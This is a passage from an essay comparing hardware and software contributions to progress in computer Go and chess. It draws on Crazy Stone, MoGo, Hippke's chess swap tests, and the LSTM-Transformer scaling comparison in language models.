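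Rémi Coulom got round that problem in 2006 with Crazy Stone, which grew its tree gradually and shifted from averaging results towards trusting the best move as evidence accumulated. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reports 100-game matches on 9×9 against GNU Go, which used about 22 seconds a game. Crazy Stone won 25% with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 and 36% with 16. That is about 45 Elo per doubling, although the printed 95% intervals are only half as wide as they should be, and the intervals for the three results overlap. On equal time, Crazy Stone was still clearly weaker than GNU Go.

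MoGo soon did much better, so a fair estimate for the 1990s should use its later strength and the speeds that earlier programmers reported. The 1993 speeds in the table come from Brügmann, who reported "several hundred" games in about a minute on a PC with a 16 MHz 286 processor, and in a few seconds on an IBM workstation. The 2003 speeds are Bouzy and Helmstetter's, and the 1997 row scales them down by clock frequency. The 19×19 column is based on Bouzy and Helmstetter's finding that a random game takes time in proportion to the area of the board.

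| Machine | 9×9 playouts per second | 9×9 playouts in 30 seconds | 19×19 playouts in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MHz PC, 1993 | about 8 | about 240 | about 50 |
| IBM workstation, 1993 | about 150 | about 4,500 | about 1,000 |
| 200 MHz PC, about 1997 | 700 to 1,000 | 21,000 to 30,000 | 4,700 to 6,700 |
| 2 GHz PC, 2003 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 210,000 to 300,000 | 47,000 to 67,000 |

In Dailey's study, MoGo matched GNU Go on the small board at a little over 2,000 playouts a move. The 1993 workstation could have run that many in half a minute. The 1997 PC could have run roughly ten times as many in that time, enough to make MoGo about 400 Elo stronger than GNU Go in the same study.

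The full board is much less favourable to tree search on a 1997 PC. MoGo needed about a million simulations a game to win half its full-board games against GNU Go, or about 7,700 a move over 130 moves. The 1997 PC would have run slightly fewer than that in half a minute a move, so tree search would have played about as well as GNU Go, or a little worse. Working backwards from MoGo's speed gives a similar answer. A dual-core processor of about 2006 ran a million simulations in three minutes, so by Moore's law a PC nine years older would have needed between one and three hours a game.

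The playout counts in these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of four. MoGo's pattern-guided playouts are slower than the purely random ones in the table, clock frequency is a crude measure of speed, and a 1997 PC might not have had enough memory for the tree. A factor of four is two doublings, which was worth at least 200 Elo at this level, or two or three stones.

Handtalk, the best program of 1997, played at about 6 kyu. GNU Go, a program of the older type running on much newer hardware, later held 5 kyu on the KGS server, about one rank stronger. Pachi, with tree search and 16 modern processors, reached 2 dan, seven ranks above Handtalk. Counting the gain from newer hardware first credits hardware with at most one of those seven ranks, or 14%. If tree search on a 1997 PC would also have played at about 6 kyu, then neither improvement was worth much without the other, and counting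 the gain from tree search first credits hardware with all seven ranks.

An error of three stones in the estimate for 1997 would lower that second figure to 57% or raise it well above 100%. Pachi was also a better program than the MoGo of 2007 and would have played better on the old machine. Even so, the two orders of counting still give very different results.

### Swap tests in chess

A proper test would run both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, did most of this for chess in 2020 and 2021.

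*Measuring hardware overhang* begins with a new program on old hardware. It estimates that on a 486 PC from 1994, Stockfish, a leading free chess program, would have played at the level of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later. The estimate adds up the Elo that Stockfish 8, a 2016 version, lost against itself each time its thinking time was halved. The loss was about 14 Elo for the last halving at the fast end and far more for those at the slow end. Self-play can exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowed program may have been stronger than estimated.

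He then ran Rebel 6, a version of one of the best chess programs of the 1990s, on new hardware. It lost all of its first 1,000 games against Stockfish 13. A score of zero doesn't give a rating, so he rented a server and played 1,911 more games. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 ± 63 Elo behind. Its rating on the modern machine was therefore about 2689, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium.

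Hippke used these results to divide the whole gain between hardware and software. Stockfish 13 on the modern machine was rated 3630, 1,215 points above Rebel on the Pentium. The faster machine gave Rebel 274 of those points, or 23%, and he credited the other 77% to software. This calculation changes the machine first, but it can also be done by changing the program first, because his test of the slowed Stockfish supplies the fourth rating, about 2850, Kasparov's level.

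| | PC of the mid-1990s | Modern processor |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2850 | 3630 |

If the program changes first, changing the machine then adds 780 points, and hardware's share is 64%. But the two Stockfish ratings are for different versions. If Stockfish 13 had been 230 Elo stronger than Stockfish 8 on the old PC, as it roughly was on modern ones, hardware's share would be 45%. The rating scales also differ, because Kasparov earned his rating against humans. Hardware and software therefore interact considerably in chess too, but each improvement alone was worth hundreds of points, which was not true in full-board Go.

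Hippke ran a shorter comparison between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in between. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation closed 189 Elo of the gap between the two versions. That is half of the 379 Elo gap in a rating list with many different programs, but 30% of the 631 Elo gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other.

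Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13. In the reverse test, Stockfish 13 had to be slowed by a factor of about 30 to match Stockfish 3, though Hippke ran only ten games. The two factors agree, so over that range better software acted like a fixed multiple of computing power, which is when dividing the credit between hardware and software makes sense. Hippke put hardware's share at about 50% over 10 years but 22% over 25, because a fixed program gains less and less from each doubling of computing power.

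Readers of his results also pointed out that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the level of play. One of them compared Stockfish with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than 1,000, so hardware looks far more important at the 1995 level. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring Fritz up to the standard of 2015, so software looks more important at that level.

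### What a Go version would need

Most of Hippke's method carries over to Go. GNU Go, Fuego, Pachi and KataGo are all free to run, and Go programs share a standard text protocol, so old ones are easier to connect than old chess programs were. Hopeless mismatches are also easier to handle in Go, because a tester can give the weaker program handicap stones, as DeepMind did in AlphaGo's tournament, instead of playing thousands of games to collect a few draws. Commercial programs such as Handtalk would be harder to include.

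Slowing down a Monte Carlo program only requires giving it fewer playouts, but slowing down a neural-network program is harder. Hippke found that chess programs with neural networks lost more strength on slow machines than classical ones did. AlphaGo Zero's larger network needs about 34 billion operations to evaluate one position, which would have taken nearly six minutes on a 1997 PC running 100 million operations a second. Without search, the network played almost as well as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A 1997 PC with enough memory could therefore have run a professional-level program at nearly six minutes a move, but training the network on that PC would have taken more than 40 million years.

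Nobody appears to have published the full swap test for Go, but parts of it have been done. DeepMind ran GNU Go on a modern machine, and Dailey ran MoGo with as few as 64 playouts a move. A tester would still have to rate the old programs at the speeds of their own time, on the full board, and on the same scale as the new ones.

### Would the ideas have helped earlier?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay about large language models, describes two views of what software progress consists of. One, which the essay loosely associates with Paul Christiano, is that people working on a problem soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Much of the later progress then comes from adapting software to new machines, because each generation makes new methods worth using. The other view is that there are many undiscovered improvements that would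 help on existing machines. Finding them would take thousands of person-years, and together they would add up to a gain of several orders of magnitude.

The best evidence that Go programs were adapted to the hardware of their time comes from Brügmann. In 1993 he had an early idea of tree search, but he set it aside because his computer was too slow. Even in 2006, Coulom wrote that a global tree search did "not seem reasonable" on the full board. His judgment proved wrong within a few years, but it would have been roughly right for a PC of the 1990s.

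Progress between 2003 and 2006 favours the view that software mattered more than hardware. Bouzy and Helmstetter had tried a shallow tree and dropped it. Three years later, Coulom made a deep tree work with a better way of combining the results. He ran his tests on an Athlon 3400+, a desktop chip with a clock only slightly faster than the 2 GHz of Bouzy and Helmstetter's machines, so faster chips explain little of the improvement. The estimate for 1997 suggests that the same idea could already have brought a large gain on the 9×9 board then.

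MoGo's improvement in 2006 also needed no new machine. In *MoGo*, Gelly, Wang and colleagues kept the program at 70,000 simulations a move and improved only how simulated games chose moves. Its score against GNU Go rose from 46.9% with uniformly random moves to 81% in November 2006, a gain of about 270 Elo. Better simulated moves take longer to choose, so the gain at equal time was smaller. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in training computation compared with ELF is a later example, since both trained on the same type of GPU.

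The disagreement comes partly from confusing an idea with a finished program. The tree search that would have beaten GNU Go on a 1997 PC is the 2008 version of MoGo, which its programmers developed by testing many versions on much faster computers. Coulom's first version lost most of its 9×9 games to GNU Go even on 2006 hardware. On a mid-1990s machine, 30 to 100 times slower, it would have won perhaps one game in ten, and Coulom would have had little reason to continue. An idea that is useful on old hardware can therefore still be very hard to discover on it.

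Faster hardware can also make existing software less useful. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argues that a tree-search program gains less from extra computing power if its built-in Go knowledge is only approximately right. With enough computation, the search finds better answers than the built-in rules, which then limit its play. The paper also doubts that pure Monte Carlo programs, without added knowledge, will reach professional strength on large boards in the foreseeable future. AlphaGo reached professional strength four years later, using knowledge that its networks had learned instead of rules that programmers had written.

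### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers have measured an interaction of this type directly in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. They trained both with varying amounts of computation and recorded how much each needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. They estimated a factor of about 77 at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017.

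Other changes gave about the same saving at every scale, including the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training) and the small refinements separating a modern Transformer from an early one. Some software improvements therefore act like a fixed multiple of computing power, while others don't. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, lists the fact that an LSTM can do better than a Transformer on some tasks among the weaknesses of treating better algorithms as extra computation.

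The 2026 essay on language models gives an example of how this affects growth accounting. Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of computation until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the later scale, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though nobody had improved them.

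The same thing can happen in Go. Let *x* be the number of doublings of computation since some starting date. Suppose the old program's rating is *a* + *e*₀*x* and the new program's is *b* + *e*₁*x*, where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the Elo each gains per doubling. The new program's lead is then

(*b* − *a*) + (*e*₁ − *e*₀)*x*

If a doubling of computing power adds *e*₁ Elo to the new program and a smaller *e*₀ to the old one, the new program's lead grows by *e*₁ − *e*₀ with every doubling, even if neither program changes. The new program is weaker below the point where the two are equal, which for MoGo and GNU Go on the full board was about 7,700 playouts a move. If MoGo gains 100 Elo from a doubling and GNU Go gains nothing, MoGo is 300 Elo ahead three doublings beyond that point. Growth accounting attributes all 300 to software if it uses GNU Go's rate, and all 300 to hardware if it uses MoGo's.

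Extending such lines far beyond the measurements is risky. Epoch AI notes that extending Gundlach and colleagues' lines to training runs of 10^23 operations gives a combined saving of over 20,000 times, mostly from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scales. But none of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth as many. Go researchers have less need to extrapolate, because they can still run GNU Go and a tree-search program at every speed from that of a 1990s PC to that of a modern server.
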